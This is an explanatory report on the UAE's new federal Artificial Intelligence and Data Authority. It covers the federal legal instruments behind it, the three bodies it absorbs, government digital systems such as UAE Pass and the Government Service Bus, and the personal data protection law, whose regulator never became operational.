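# The UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority

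## What was announced, and how the UAE's federal government works

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority is a federal body of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) responsible for government data, artificial intelligence and digital public services. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister, approved its creation on 14 June 2026. The Authority is to take over the work of three bodies: the Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications (the AI Office); the digital government sector of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), the federal telecoms regulator; and the UAE Data Office, the data protection regulator that the federal government provided for in 2021. According to the official English statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the Authority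 reports directly to the Cabinet, and its chairman is Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

The body has one Arabic name, الهيئة الاتحادية للذكاء الاصطناعي والبيانات, and several English ones. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan used the Arabic name on the day of the announcement, in *محمد بن راشد يعتمد إنشاء الهيئة الاتحادية للذكاء الاصطناعي والبيانات* (2026). It literally means "the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data", and both Emirates 24/7's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishment of Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (2026), for Gulf News, translate it that way. The Dubai Media Office called it the "Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority". Al Jundi's *Mohammed bin Rashid Approves Establishment of the Federal Artificial Intelligence and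 Data* uses "Federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority". The names of the merged bodies vary too. For example, the UAE Data Office and the Emirates Data Office are the same office.

### The federation and its institutions

The UAE consists of seven emirates, each headed by a hereditary ruler: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ras Al Khaimah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain and Fujairah. Under the constitution (Constitute Project, *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, 1971), the seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority. Each emirate has one vote. Substantive decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so either of these two can block a decision. Julie M. Simmons, writing for the Forum of Federations, describes the constitution as a compromise between emirates that wanted a more centralised state, as Sheikh Zayed of Abu Dhabi advocated,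 and emirates that wanted to keep their autonomy, as Sheikh Rashid of Dubai did.

The Supreme Council elects a President and a Vice President from its members for five-year terms. The President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan of Abu Dhabi, signs federal laws and, with the Council's approval, appoints the Prime Minister. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, who approved the Authority, is Ruler of Dubai, Vice President and Prime Minister. He therefore sits on the Supreme Council and chairs the Cabinet, to which the Authority reports.

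The Cabinet, or Council of Ministers, is the federation's executive. It drafts bills and the budget, issues regulations and supervises the federal departments. It meets in private and decides by majority vote. Its members answer to the President and the Supreme Council, so a body like the Authority is ultimately accountable to the rulers.

The federal parliament, called the Federal National Council, has less power. Electoral colleges nominated by the rulers choose half of its 40 members, and the other half are appointed, according to the Ministry of State for Federal National Council Affairs' *FNC Members*. The Council debates federal bills and may amend or reject them, but the President can promulgate a bill it has rejected if the Supreme Council approves. Ministers must answer its members' questions. It can also make recommendations, which the Cabinet may decline if it gives reasons. The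 National calls it an advisory body in *Council was created in 1972 and acts as advisory body*.

### Laws, decree-laws and resolutions

Much of this report depends on the difference between announcing something and putting it into law. UAE law has several instruments of different rank. Ahmed Al Shehhi, an expert on federal legislation, described five of them in a 2020 lecture, reported in the Ministry of State for Federal National Council Affairs' *Ministry of State for FNC Affairs Hosts Interactive Meeting on Federal Legislations* (2020).

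A federal law goes through the longest process. The Cabinet drafts it, the Federal National Council discusses it, the Supreme Council approves it and the President signs it. The state must then publish it in the Official Gazette within two weeks. It takes effect a month after publication unless the law sets another date.

A decree-law has the same force as an ordinary federal law but can be issued more quickly. The UAE Government's *Issuing federal laws and decrees* explains that the President and the Cabinet may issue one together when a matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is not in session. The decree-law goes to the Supreme Council within a week and loses its force if the Council rejects it. If the Council approves it, the Federal National Council is only informed at its next meeting. Although this procedure is formally an exception for emergencies, it has become an ordinary way to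 legislate, and was used for the Personal Data Protection Law of 2021 (PDPL).

Two other instruments are easily confused with it because of their names. The President issues federal decrees under powers he already holds, typically to make appointments. The Cabinet issues Cabinet resolutions on its own, without needing the Supreme Council or the Federal National Council. Decisions by individual ministers rank below these.

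Implementing regulations, also called executive regulations, are the detailed rules that a law needs before anyone can fully apply it. For example, a law may require a company to report a leak of personal data but leave the deadline and format to the regulations. The Cabinet usually issues them as a resolution, though it can delegate the task to a minister or another public authority. The constitution forbids the Cabinet from using them to amend or suspend the law they implement, or to exempt anyone from it.

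A law cannot guarantee that its implementing regulations will appear on time. The National's *FNC sets deadlines for new laws*, published during Sheikh Khalifa's presidency, described gaps of up to five years between a law's passing and its coming into effect, and reported that members of the Federal National Council wanted drafting deadlines to close them. The Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) has also been delayed. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) noted that its implementing regulations had still not appeared in June 2026.

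### How a federal authority comes into being

A federal authority is one kind of federal entity, the general term for ministries and agencies of the national government rather than of the individual emirates. Unlike a ministry, it has its own legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and run a budget in its own name.

The nearest recent parallel to the new Authority is the National Media Authority, which also replaced three existing bodies. Its founding law, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law No. (11) of 2025* (2025), shows what such a law has to settle. It gives the media authority legal personality, places it under the Cabinet, and lists 23 powers and duties. It provides for a chairman, whom a separate federal decree appoints, and allows for a board of trustees to advise him. Under the merger terms, the media authority inherits the old bodies' contracts and obligations,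 Cabinet decisions transfer the staff at the same grade and pay, and the decree-laws that founded two of the old bodies lapse. Mergers need this last step because a press statement cannot remove powers that rest on a law, and a Cabinet resolution ranks too low to repeal one.

The President signed the media decree-law on 30 September 2025, and its official record, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Establishing and Regulating the National Media Authority* (2025), gives the same date for its publication in issue 808 of the Official Gazette. The government's legislation portal announced it only on 18 December, in UAE Legislation's *UAE Government Issues a Federal Decree-Law* (2025), two weeks before it took effect. A founding law can therefore exist for eleven weeks with little public notice, so a month or two of silence is weak evidence that no such law exists. According to the record,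 the Arabic text prevails over the English, so the Authority's Arabic name is the safer one to search for.

The order was tidier for the Federal Authority for Ambulance and Civil Defence. UAE Legislation's *UAE President issues a Federal Decree Law establishing the Federal Authority* (2025) reported, together in October 2025, the decree-law that created the body and the decree that made the Minister of Health and Prevention its chairman.

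Federal authorities are commonly set up by decree-law, but the Federal Youth Authority rests on a Cabinet resolution, UAE Legislation's *Cabinet Resolution No. (22) of 2024* (2024), which replaced a 2018 resolution. It too has legal personality and reports to the Cabinet. The Minister of State for Youth Affairs is its chairman by virtue of office, and the resolution provides for no board. Having a minister of state as chairman looks much like the arrangement announced for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. However, the youth body did not have to absorb a sector of a telecoms regulator or an office with duties under a data protection law.

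UAE Legislation's *Cabinet Resolution No. (40) of 2024* (2024) sets the general rules for federal authorities that have a board of directors. The board normally has five to thirteen members, who serve renewable three-year terms. It is the highest authority inside the body and answers to the Cabinet for strategy, budget proposals and internal controls. The body's chief official and senior managers may not sit on it. These rules give the board some independence from the people it supervises, a safeguard that an authority with only a chairman lacks.

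The Dubai Media Office's statement of 14 June named a chairman but no board, and did not cite a decree-law or a resolution. The Arabic text in Al Bayan used the future tense for the transfer of powers and resources.

### Federal powers, the mainland and the free zones

The constitution gives the federation two lists of powers and leaves everything else to the emirates. For matters on the first list, the federation both makes the law and carries it out. These include defence, foreign affairs, immigration, education, public health, federal taxes, and telephone and wireless services, which is why the telecoms regulator is a federal body. For matters on the second list, the federation makes the law, but the emirates may carry out much of it. This list covers labour relations, banks, company law, intellectual property and the major civil, commercial and criminal codes. Any part of an emirate's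 law that conflicts with a valid federal law is void.

Neither list includes data, computing or digital government, which is unsurprising in a text from 1971. As a result, each emirate runs its own offices and digital services. Dubai has a Digital Dubai Authority for this purpose, which launched a family of AI-generated characters in July 2025 to explain the emirate's online services, according to Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026). A Dubai resident may deal with a federal ministry for a residence visa and a Dubai department for a business licence. The new Authority has a different role with each, because its announced mandate covers compliance for federal entities but only alignment and integration between federal and local projects.

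Federal law also applies differently in financial free zones. The constitution lets the federation decide how to set up these zones and how far to exempt them from federal law. The country has two, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), each with its own civil and commercial law. The mainland is the UAE outside the free zones, where federal civil and commercial law applies. The country also has many other free zones, for trade, media or logistics, which offer companies special terms but don't have their own civil and commercial law as the DIFC and ADGM do.

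The DIFC and the ADGM each have a data protection commissioner who works independently of the PDPL. Morgan Lewis describes both as active regulators that issue decisions, impose sanctions and publish guidance. A company with offices in the DIFC and on the mainland therefore has to follow two sets of data protection rules, and in June 2026 only the DIFC's rules had a working regulator.

Federal bodies can have powers in free zones. The decree-law on the National Media Authority, for example, expressly applies the authority's monitoring of media content, and the licensing rules it proposes, to outlets there. How far such powers extend depends on the federal authority's founding text and the free zone's existing exemptions.

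### Agentic AI

In his English statement, the Prime Minister promised a government that runs on "data and agentic AI". Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks and take actions as well as answering questions. When someone applies to renew a licence, for example, an ordinary chatbot can tell them which documents to send and what the fee is. An agent can read the application, look up the applicant's record in another department's database, ask for a missing certificate, work out the fee and enter the renewed licence in the register. Its designers may require an official's approval before the last step or let it finish alone.

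That choice matters because chatbots and agents fail differently. If a chatbot gets a rule wrong, the applicant gets bad advice, but an official can still catch the mistake. An agent that makes the same mistake may grant a licence to someone who should not have one, or cancel one that someone needs, before any person has looked at the file. Agents also need access to records held by different offices, so their use is closely tied to who manages government data.

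The government had introduced a first group of agents in May 2026, before the announcement. They were for tax auditing, procurement, technical support and "customer happiness", the government's term for customer service, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government* (2026).

The Arabic announcement describes the technology more modestly than the English one. Al Bayan's text uses the term الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد, "assistive artificial intelligence", with the English words "Agentic AI" beside it in places. The English describes a government that runs on these systems, while the Arabic describes systems that support the government's tools. An Arabic reader could reasonably picture an official with a capable helper, while an English reader could reasonably picture a process that needs no official.

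## 2017 to 2025: the three bodies that were merged

The Authority is to replace a minister's office, one sector of a telecoms regulator and a data protection regulator that was established in law but barely operated. Each had a different legal basis, and only the telecoms regulator ran large systems that the public used every day.

### The AI Office and its minister

The AI Office grew out of a ministerial post. On 19 October 2017 the Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced a new Cabinet that included a Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The President at the time, Sheikh Khalifa, had approved the restructuring that created the post, according to *UAE gets minister for 'Artificial Intelligence'* (Chan, 2017). The new minister was Omar Sultan Al Olama, then 27, who had been deputy director of future development in the Prime Minister's Office and was managing director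 of the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai. He was the first minister for AI in any country, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. The Prime Minister's stated aim was to make the UAE the "world's most prepared country" for the technology.

In July 2020 a wider restructuring of the federal government enlarged Al Olama's portfolio. Lexis Middle East's *Weekly Spotlight* (2020) gave his new title as Minister of State for Digital Economy, Artificial Intelligence and Teleworking Applications. The official English version puts artificial intelligence first and uses "remote work" instead of "teleworking". According to the UAE Government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO*, his duties now included using AI to improve government performance, increasing the digital economy's share of GDP and making the UAE an international reference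 for remote work. In 2023 he also became Director General of the Prime Minister's Office (UAE Cabinet, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*).

The official accounts link the AI Office to these appointments and cite no founding law. The office reported to the Prime Minister and the Cabinet through the minister. Al Olama's position close to the Prime Minister probably gave the office more influence than any formal power it had.

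### The National AI Strategy 2031

The office's main planning document is the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. It is undated but refers to the 2019 World Government Summit as a future event, so it probably dates from late 2018. Its eight objectives include building the country's reputation as a place for AI companies, training workers, sharing data and regulating the technology.

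The strategy gives the AI Office a supporting role. The office was to broker partnerships, help ministries use AI in their projects and train people. It had already paid for research into an algorithm that detects tuberculosis on X-rays, and it was preparing courses for officials who would act as AI experts in their own ministries. It also aimed to train every senior leader in government. A separate council, with members from the federal government and all seven emirates, was responsible for overseeing the strategy. The strategy calls it the UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, while Dubai Media Incorporated's *We want AI to be present in our daily life* calls it the Emirates Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transactions.

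The best-known number in the strategy is AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra economic output. It began as a calculation of what was technically possible, though Morgan Lewis calls it a target. Using national statistics, the strategy team estimated how much existing technology could add to each industry if every industry automated as far as it could. These estimates added up to 26% more output.

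The strategy also cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add AED 353 billion to GDP by 2030, or 13.6%. The strategy team described the similarity to its own estimate of AED 335 billion, or 26% of output, as almost a coincidence. The team's percentage implies total output of about AED 1.3 trillion, while PwC's implies GDP of about AED 2.6 trillion. PwC was projecting yearly productivity growth into a much larger future economy, while the team was estimating the full potential of the technology that existed then in the economy of the time. The team's figure is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a forecast. It is also a poor way to judge the AI Office or its successor, because economic statistics do not separate growth due to AI from other growth.

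The strategy also cites an estimate that automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administrative services, about 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. Since around 70% of employed Emiratis worked in the public sector, the strategy treats retraining government workers as especially urgent.

The second is about data. The UAE had published 537 open data sets, compared with 1,280 in Turkey and more than 10,000 in Canada. The strategy proposes a data-sharing programme with a common standard and a single secure infrastructure, and cites Estonia's X-Road, which connects government and private databases. The AI Office could propose such a system, but the telecoms regulator controlled the federal network and the exchange of records between agencies.

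### What the AI Office's documents could require

Besides the strategy, the office mostly produced guides and statements of principle. The clearest example is *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (UAE Government, 2024). Its twelve principles include safety, privacy, transparency, human oversight and the avoidance of algorithmic bias (unfair treatment of some groups by an AI system). Each gets a sentence or a short paragraph. The safety principle states that the UAE "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks", but the charter does not specify who could order a removal. It also affirms the value of human judgment in its principle on human oversight, without listing any decision that a person must make.

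The last principle is compliance with treaties and local laws, which apply with or without the charter. The charter itself creates no duties. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons noted that it gives no details on enforcement or penalties, and expected more on both. Ashurst's *UAE* likewise describes the country's AI guidelines and principles as non-binding. The UAE Government's *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* introduces another document, which covers international partnerships and common guidelines.

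The government's first AI strategy, in 2017, included a planned "government law on the safe use of AI" among its themes, according to the UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. At the end of 2025, the country still had no general regulation of AI, according to CMS's *Technology and Data*. By then, the government had placed a chief executive officer for AI in every ministry and federal entity. A minister who neglected a strategy launched by the Prime Minister might have faced political consequences, but would not have broken any law.

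### How a telecoms regulator came to run digital government

TDRA began in 2003 as the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority, under *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications*. It licensed telephone companies and allocated radio frequencies. Another federal body, the General Information Authority, handled government computing.

The Prime Minister later merged that body into the regulator by resolution. According to Gulf News' *Online government services to be enhanced*, he wanted better online services and stronger infrastructure for them. The employees kept their job descriptions and salaries, and the regulator took over the old body's rights, duties and budget. Its new role was to supervise the federal e-government project, propose laws for online services and set policy for government information technology. The timeline in TDRA's *Digital Transformation Enablers*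 (2021) dates this role to 2009.

The TDRA traces its supervision of federal digital government to a 2011 law in Zawya's *TDRA announces 1bln transactions via GSB*, and says a decree of 27 September 2020 added "digital government" to its functions and name. It had therefore been doing the work for about eleven years before the telecoms law listed the powers in full.

Under the amended law, TDRA proposes digital strategies and legislation, sets technical standards, runs shared systems and reports to the Cabinet on how far federal bodies comply with the standards. The powers listed do not include fining or overruling a ministry. TDRA's board submits its main policies to the Cabinet for approval. Its director general, Majed Sultan Al Mesmar, also served as the country's chief information officer, and the digital government sector had its own deputy director general. In July 2022 the Cabinet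 added a Higher Committee for Government Digital Transformation to guide federal entities, according to the UAE Government's *Overseeing digital transformation in the UAE*.

The sector's practical influence came from its shared systems, which federal entities had good reason to use. Under a policy that the Cabinet approved on 31 March 2021, federal entities were also to build new digital projects on them, according to TDRA's *Annex (1) Digital Government Enablers* (2021). The base layer is FedNet, a private network with its own cloud. It connects federal entities to one another and to the emirates' networks, and rents them computing power, storage and backup from two data centres.

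### UAE Pass

UAE Pass is a digital identity on a mobile phone. TDRA, Digital Dubai and the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority launched it in 2018. To register, a user downloads the app, scans their Emirates ID (the national identity card), checks the data and lets the app verify their face. The phone then stores a cryptographic key in protected hardware, and the user unlocks the key with a PIN or a fingerprint.

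Suppose the user now wants to log in to a ministry's website:

1. The user chooses UAE Pass on the site, which passes the request on through OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one system confirm a user's identity to another. UAE PASS's *Overview* sets out this method for developers.
2. The website shows a number, and the user confirms it in the app. This ties the approval to that particular login.
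3. The app checks the user's face. Biometric Update's *UAE Pass gets security enhancement, new uses as digital ID adoption soars* describes this step and the one before it.
4. UAE Pass sends the user back to the ministry's site with the result, as the developers' page UAE PASS's *Obtain Authorization Code* explains.

This lets the ministry identify the user without storing a password. UAE Pass checks only a phone number and an email address for the lowest level of account, and also verifies the Emirates ID for higher levels.

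Users can also sign documents with the app. Through its "digital vault", they can request official documents, such as certificates, directly from the agency that issued them and share them with a bank or another office. A blockchain, a ledger that several organisations keep jointly, records the requests and the sharing so that auditors can trace them later.

UAE Pass grew from more than 2.66 million registered users in 2021 to more than 12 million by 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *WEF Names UAE PASS a Global Benchmark for Digital Identity*. In July 2025 people used it for 1.5 million transactions a day, according to Alzaabi's (2025) *UAE PASS evolving toward a smarter, people-first future*. That year 340 entities offered 15,000 services through it, according to Gulf News' *340 entities, including 118 private sector firms, now offer services*. Dubai and Abu Dhabi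 are partners in UAE Pass, so merging federal bodies can give the Authority only the federal share of the project.

### The federal portal and the exchange of data

On the federal portal, U.ae, a visitor looks up a service, such as a golden visa, reads the conditions and goes on to the agency that provides it. In May 2026 TDRA reported more than 11 million users for the portal over the previous 12 months, and visa and residency pages accounted for over 20% of views, according to Zawya's *The UAE continues its leadership in digital transformation*.

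In 2019, TDRA, then called TRA, was developing a single app for over 4,000 federal and local services, according to its publication *The UAE mGovernment* (2019). Its 2021 plans included one app and web portal on which agencies could place their services with little or no programming. In 2026, however, TDRA still described U.ae as a starting point that connects users with government institutions.

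Agencies exchange records through the Government Service Bus. In computing, a "bus" is a shared channel through which different systems send each other messages. UAE Government's *Government Service Bus* (2018) describes the problem the bus was meant to solve. Agencies worked separately, so people carried papers from one office to the next, and each office stored its own copy of the same data, which might be out of date.

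An agency that holds useful records sets up a service on the bus for checking a specific fact, such as whether a person has a certain licence. The service appears in a catalogue for other agencies. When an official in another agency opens a case, that agency's computer sends a request through the bus, and the system holding the record returns the answer. Each agency needs one connection to the bus instead of a separate one to every other agency. The bus can also carry files and process requests in batches. The emirates have their own buses, which connect to the federal one.

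The Government Services Bus began with ten federal entities. In the trial phase it improved ten main services and saved 57,831 customer visits and 7,460 working days a year, according to the UAE Government's *Government Services Bus (GSB)*. Transactions rose from 57.6 million in 2019 to 117.65 million in 2020. The total later passed one billion, across 470 services and more than 200 participating federal, local and private entities.

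These figures come from the government and measure use, not quality. They still show that the digital government sector brought the Authority working systems on a national scale. Records stayed with the agencies that collected them, because the bus did not bring the data together, and the 470 services covered only the questions they had been designed to answer.

### The UAE Data Office

The UAE Data Office had the most complete founding text of the three bodies but the fewest results. Sheikh Khalifa signed the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) on 20 September 2021, the same day as the PDPL. The decree took effect on 27 September, according to Legal Wires. The Cabinet did not announce the PDPL until 28 November, according to DataGuidance's *United Arab Emirates Federal*.

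The decree-law attached the office to the Cabinet and gave it legal personality and its own budget. Its eleven powers covered most of what a data protection regulator does. The office could propose policy and legislation, approve standards for monitoring compliance, issue guidance, receive complaints and investigate. It was also to represent the country abroad in its field. The eleventh power covered anything else that other laws or the Cabinet might add.

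The office could hardly start without a director general. Appointed by federal decree, the director general was to hire the staff, propose the office's regulations and report to the Cabinet every year. TDRA was to provide administrative and logistical support for the first two years, but even this depended on the director general, who was to propose the necessary Cabinet resolutions.

Several sources indicate that the UAE Data Office never fully started work. Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* (2024) found it "not publicly operational" at the end of 2024, more than three years after its founding. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2025* (2025) called it formally established but not yet fully operational in enforcement. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis wrote that it had never become fully operational in practice. The UAE Government's *Data protection laws* page uses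 the future tense, saying the office "will act as" the federal regulator.

This evidence shows that companies and individuals had no working regulator to turn to, but it does not prove that the office had no staff or did no work. Most of it comes from lawyers outside the office, who would notice a published decision or a complaints form but not a small team drafting rules in private. The government page may also be out of date.

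### A ministry that wants another agency's records

If the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation had wanted an AI service in 2025 to suggest jobs to new graduates, it would have needed the graduates' records from the Ministry of Education.

A ministry with a project might have gone first to the AI Office, which could train its staff, introduce it to a technology company and give it the charter. The ministry did not need the office's approval, and the office had no power to rule that the project was lawful.

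The employment ministry had to ask the Ministry of Education for the records. Both ministries had been among the first ten entities on the Government Service Bus, so they were already connected. If the catalogue already had a service for checking a degree, TDRA's digital government sector could help the employment ministry use it for one graduate at a time. But training or testing an AI model on all graduates' records would have required the two ministries to agree on a new service or a bulk transfer. TDRA could set the technical standard and make the link, but its listed powers did not include forcing the Ministry of Education to share the records. TDRA would also have provided the login through UAE Pass and, if the employment ministry wished, the servers on FedNet.

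A private contractor that obtained government data through TDRA's marketplace for companies faced a stricter rule. The terms of the UAE API Marketplace (2022) allowed it to use the data only for the purpose the supplying agency had approved. For records from Dubai's or Abu Dhabi's own departments, the ministry would also have had to deal with that emirate's digital authority.

The remaining question was privacy, because the graduates had given their details in order to study and a computer would now use them to decide which jobs to show. The UAE Data Office, the obvious body to ask, was not operating. Even if it had been, it might have had little authority here because, according to STA Law Firm's *UAE issues landmark federal data protection law*, the PDPL excludes government authorities. The two ministries would have had to settle the question themselves. A graduate who thought the service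 had treated them unfairly could complain through 171, TDRA's federal complaints system, which would have passed the case to the ministry responsible for the service.

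## 2021 to 2026: a data protection law without a working regulator

The PDPL is the UAE's general law on how companies may use information about people. It has been in force since 2 January 2022 and shares many principles with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (Chambers, *Investing In... 2026*, 2026). The UAE Government says the PDPL was the first federal law it drafted in partnership with major technology companies.

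### Whom the law covers

The law protects personal data, which is any data about a person who could be identified from it, directly or by linking it with other data. Names, voices, identity numbers and locations count. Most duties fall on the controller, the company or person that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. An online shop, for example, is the controller of its customers' records, and the cloud company that stores them is a processor. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) applies to controllers and processors in the UAE, and to foreign ones that process the data of people in the country.

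The widest exemption is for the state. The law does not apply to "government data", to government entities that control or process personal data, or to personal data held by the security and judicial authorities. It does not define "government data" or "government entities". Companies wholly owned by the federal or a local government can be controllers under the law, so a state-owned property company is probably covered while a ministry is not.

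The PDPL exempts health data and banking and credit data only where other legislation already regulates them. A 2019 federal law covers health data, including in the free zones, and a 2010 law covers credit information. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists the Central Bank as the regulator for bank customers' data and the health authorities for patients' data. Because the exemption applies to the data rather than the institution, a hospital's personnel files probably still fall under the PDPL.

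Companies in a free zone are exempt from the PDPL if the zone has its own data protection legislation, as the DIFC and the ADGM do. A trading company in a free zone without such legislation has to follow the law like any company on the mainland.

### When a company may use personal data

By default, nobody may process personal data without the person's consent. Consent must be specific and clear, the controller must be able to prove it, and the person may withdraw it at any time.

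The law then lists ten exceptions. A company may process data without consent to perform a contract with the person, for example, or to meet a legal obligation, defend a legal claim, provide health care or protect the public interest. Companies in Europe rely heavily on a further ground in the GDPR, which lets them process data for their own "legitimate interests", such as preventing fraud, if these outweigh the person's interests. The PDPL has no equivalent, although the implementing regulations may add further exceptions. A mainland company that screens its customers for fraud therefore has to fit the work under another ground or ask for their consent.

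Whatever its legal ground for processing data, the company must collect the data for a clear purpose, take no more than it needs, keep it accurate and secure, and delete or anonymise it once the purpose has ended.

Companies may send personal data to countries that the UAE Data Office has approved, either because they have adequate data protection laws and a body to enforce them or because they share a data protection agreement with the UAE. To send data to any other country, a company needs a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent, a contract that binds the recipient to the PDPL's standards, or a court case that requires the data.

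### People's rights and automated decisions

People can ask a company, free of charge, what types of data it processes about them, why, and who it will share the data with. They can have mistakes corrected. In some cases, they can also have their data deleted, have its use restricted or move it to another company. They can stop a company from using their data for direct marketing.

The rule most relevant to AI lets people object to decisions that result from automated processing, especially decisions that have legal consequences or harm them. The law's definition of automated processing includes systems that work with "limited human supervision", so a company probably could not avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result with a click.

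If a letting agency's software rejects someone who wants to rent a flat, the applicant can object and ask for a person to review the decision. The applicant loses the right to object if they agreed to automated processing beforehand, if the contract provides for it or if another law requires it. Even then, the agency must involve a person in the review if the applicant asks.

The PDPL lets companies make decisions about people solely by automated means and lets those people challenge the decisions afterwards. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes a stronger right than the law's wording gives, a right not to be subject to such decisions. Companies must, however, assess the risks before they use automated processing to evaluate people systematically in ways that seriously affect them.

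If a federal AI agent rejects someone's licence application, that person has no right to a human review under the PDPL, because the law exempts ministries.

### What waits for the implementing regulations

In the official English translation, 14 of the law's 31 articles refer to the implementing regulations, although BSA Law's *Data Protection in the UAE* (2024) stated that most do. A company would need to consult several of these 14 articles in its everyday work. Filling two other gaps in the law depends on separate decisions by the UAE Data Office or the Cabinet.

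| Subject | What the law settles | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for processing | Consent and ten exceptions | Any further exceptions |
| Data breaches | What a report must contain and who receives it | The deadline and the procedure |
| Data protection officers | Companies need one for high-risk processing | Which technologies and volumes of data count |
| Transfers abroad | The two routes | The office's approvals of countries, and detailed conditions for other transfers |
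| Companies that process little data | The office may exempt them | The criteria |
| Penalties | The office imposes them | The Cabinet's list of violations and fines |

The law gave the Cabinet six months from 20 September 2021 to issue the regulations, so they were due in March 2022. But the Cabinet was to act on a proposal from the UAE Data Office's director general. The list of penalties and any decision to let an emirate's own authorities exercise some of the office's powers also required a proposal from the director general. If the office had no working head, this could therefore delay the regulations, the penalties and the transfer of powers to emirate authorities, which were the most obvious substitute for the office.

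Under the PDPL, a customer who believes a company has misused their data may complain to the UAE Data Office. The office examines the case and, if it finds a violation, imposes a penalty from the Cabinet's list. The company then has 30 days to contest the penalty before the director general. Every step requires the office, and the penalty also requires the list. The PDPL provides no separate right to claim compensation in court, so a customer seeking damages would have to rely on other laws.

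It is also unclear how far companies must already comply. The law is in force, but it gives them six months to comply after the regulations are issued, and the Cabinet may extend this by another six. A company could argue that this period has not begun. Chambers' investment guide similarly describes the PDPL as in force but not yet enforced. Hadef & Partners' *Understanding and complying with the UAE Federal Data Protection Law* is stricter, treating the duty to report breaches as current, with only the maximum reporting period undefined. The stricter reading is safer for companies to plan around, since a future regulator might examine old breaches.

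### The same breach on the mainland and in the DIFC

Suppose an attacker copies 40,000 customer records from an online furniture shop. The records contain names, addresses, phone numbers and past orders.

If the shop is a mainland company, it must report the breach to the UAE Data Office when it learns of it. The report must describe the cause, the approximate scale, the likely effects and the steps the shop has taken. The shop must also tell its customers if the breach compromises their privacy. The regulations were to set the deadlines for both, and there is no working office to receive the report. While it waits for one, the shop can keep a record of the breach and still warn its customers.

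The shop cannot work out what fine it risks. There was still no schedule of fines in July 2026, according to *UAE's New AI and Data Regulator Raises Compliance Stakes for Businesses*, MENA Startup Digest's short summary of a report by the business news site AGBI. The federal cybercrime law may help the police pursue the attacker, but it does not fill the gap in the PDPL.

If the shop is a DIFC company, it must report the breach to the DIFC's Commissioner of Data Protection as soon as practicable, according to Mondaq's *DIFC and ADGM data protection regimes*. There is no fixed deadline, but the Commissioner may consider an unjustified delay when deciding on enforcement. In the ADGM, the deadline is 72 hours, and a company that misses it must justify the delay. The DIFC shop must also warn the affected customers if the breach puts them at high risk.

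Having its data stolen does not in itself put the DIFC shop in violation, but it risks a fine if, for example, its security was poor or it reported the theft late. *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Khan and Khan, 2025) lists scheduled fines of $10,000 to $100,000 per type of violation. The Commissioner can impose several at once and, for flagrant or repeated violations, add a general fine that had no upper limit at the end of 2024, according to Baker McKenzie.

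Customers of the DIFC shop can also sue the company directly under an amendment in force since 15 July 2025. They can claim for distress as well as financial loss, according to Kennedys' *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law*. Before the amendment, they had to complain to the Commissioner first and could then seek compensation in court only in limited circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025).

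The DIFC law also covers companies from outside the zone that process data inside it as part of stable arrangements. Hadef & Partners' *An analysis of adopted amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law* cites a 2024 court decision involving Careem, a ride-hailing company, to show how many outside businesses this could include. A mainland shop with a stable arrangement in the DIFC might therefore have to answer to the Commissioner.

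### How the DIFC and the ADGM enforce their laws

The DIFC Commissioner mostly does routine supervision. DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* reports that in 2024 the office carried out 331 inspections and 310 thematic assessments, in which it asked a group of companies the same questions. The office issued 173 final decisions on fines in 2023 and 64 in 2024. These fines were for basic failures, such as not renewing a registration, not completing an annual assessment or not replying to an investigator.

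Investigations into how companies treated people's data were much rarer. The office had three unresolved investigations in 2024. Its investigations led to two published decision notices in 2022, none in 2023 and one each in 2024 and 2025. An earlier version of DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* lists four complaints and four breach reports in the first half of 2023. Four breach reports in six months is very low for a financial centre where more than 800 new companies registered in part of 2022. Companies may have had few breaches or may not have reported them all.

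The routine work had some effect. Companies in the DIFC must tell the Commissioner whether they process personal data, and in 2020 almost a third of new companies (220 of 735) said they did not. That answer was often wrong, since even a small firm usually keeps records of its staff and clients. In 2021 the Commissioner's office questioned retail and financial technology companies that had given it, and fined some that refused to correct it. The office also simplified the form. In the part of 2022 for which it published figures, the share had fallen to about 11% (90 of 806).

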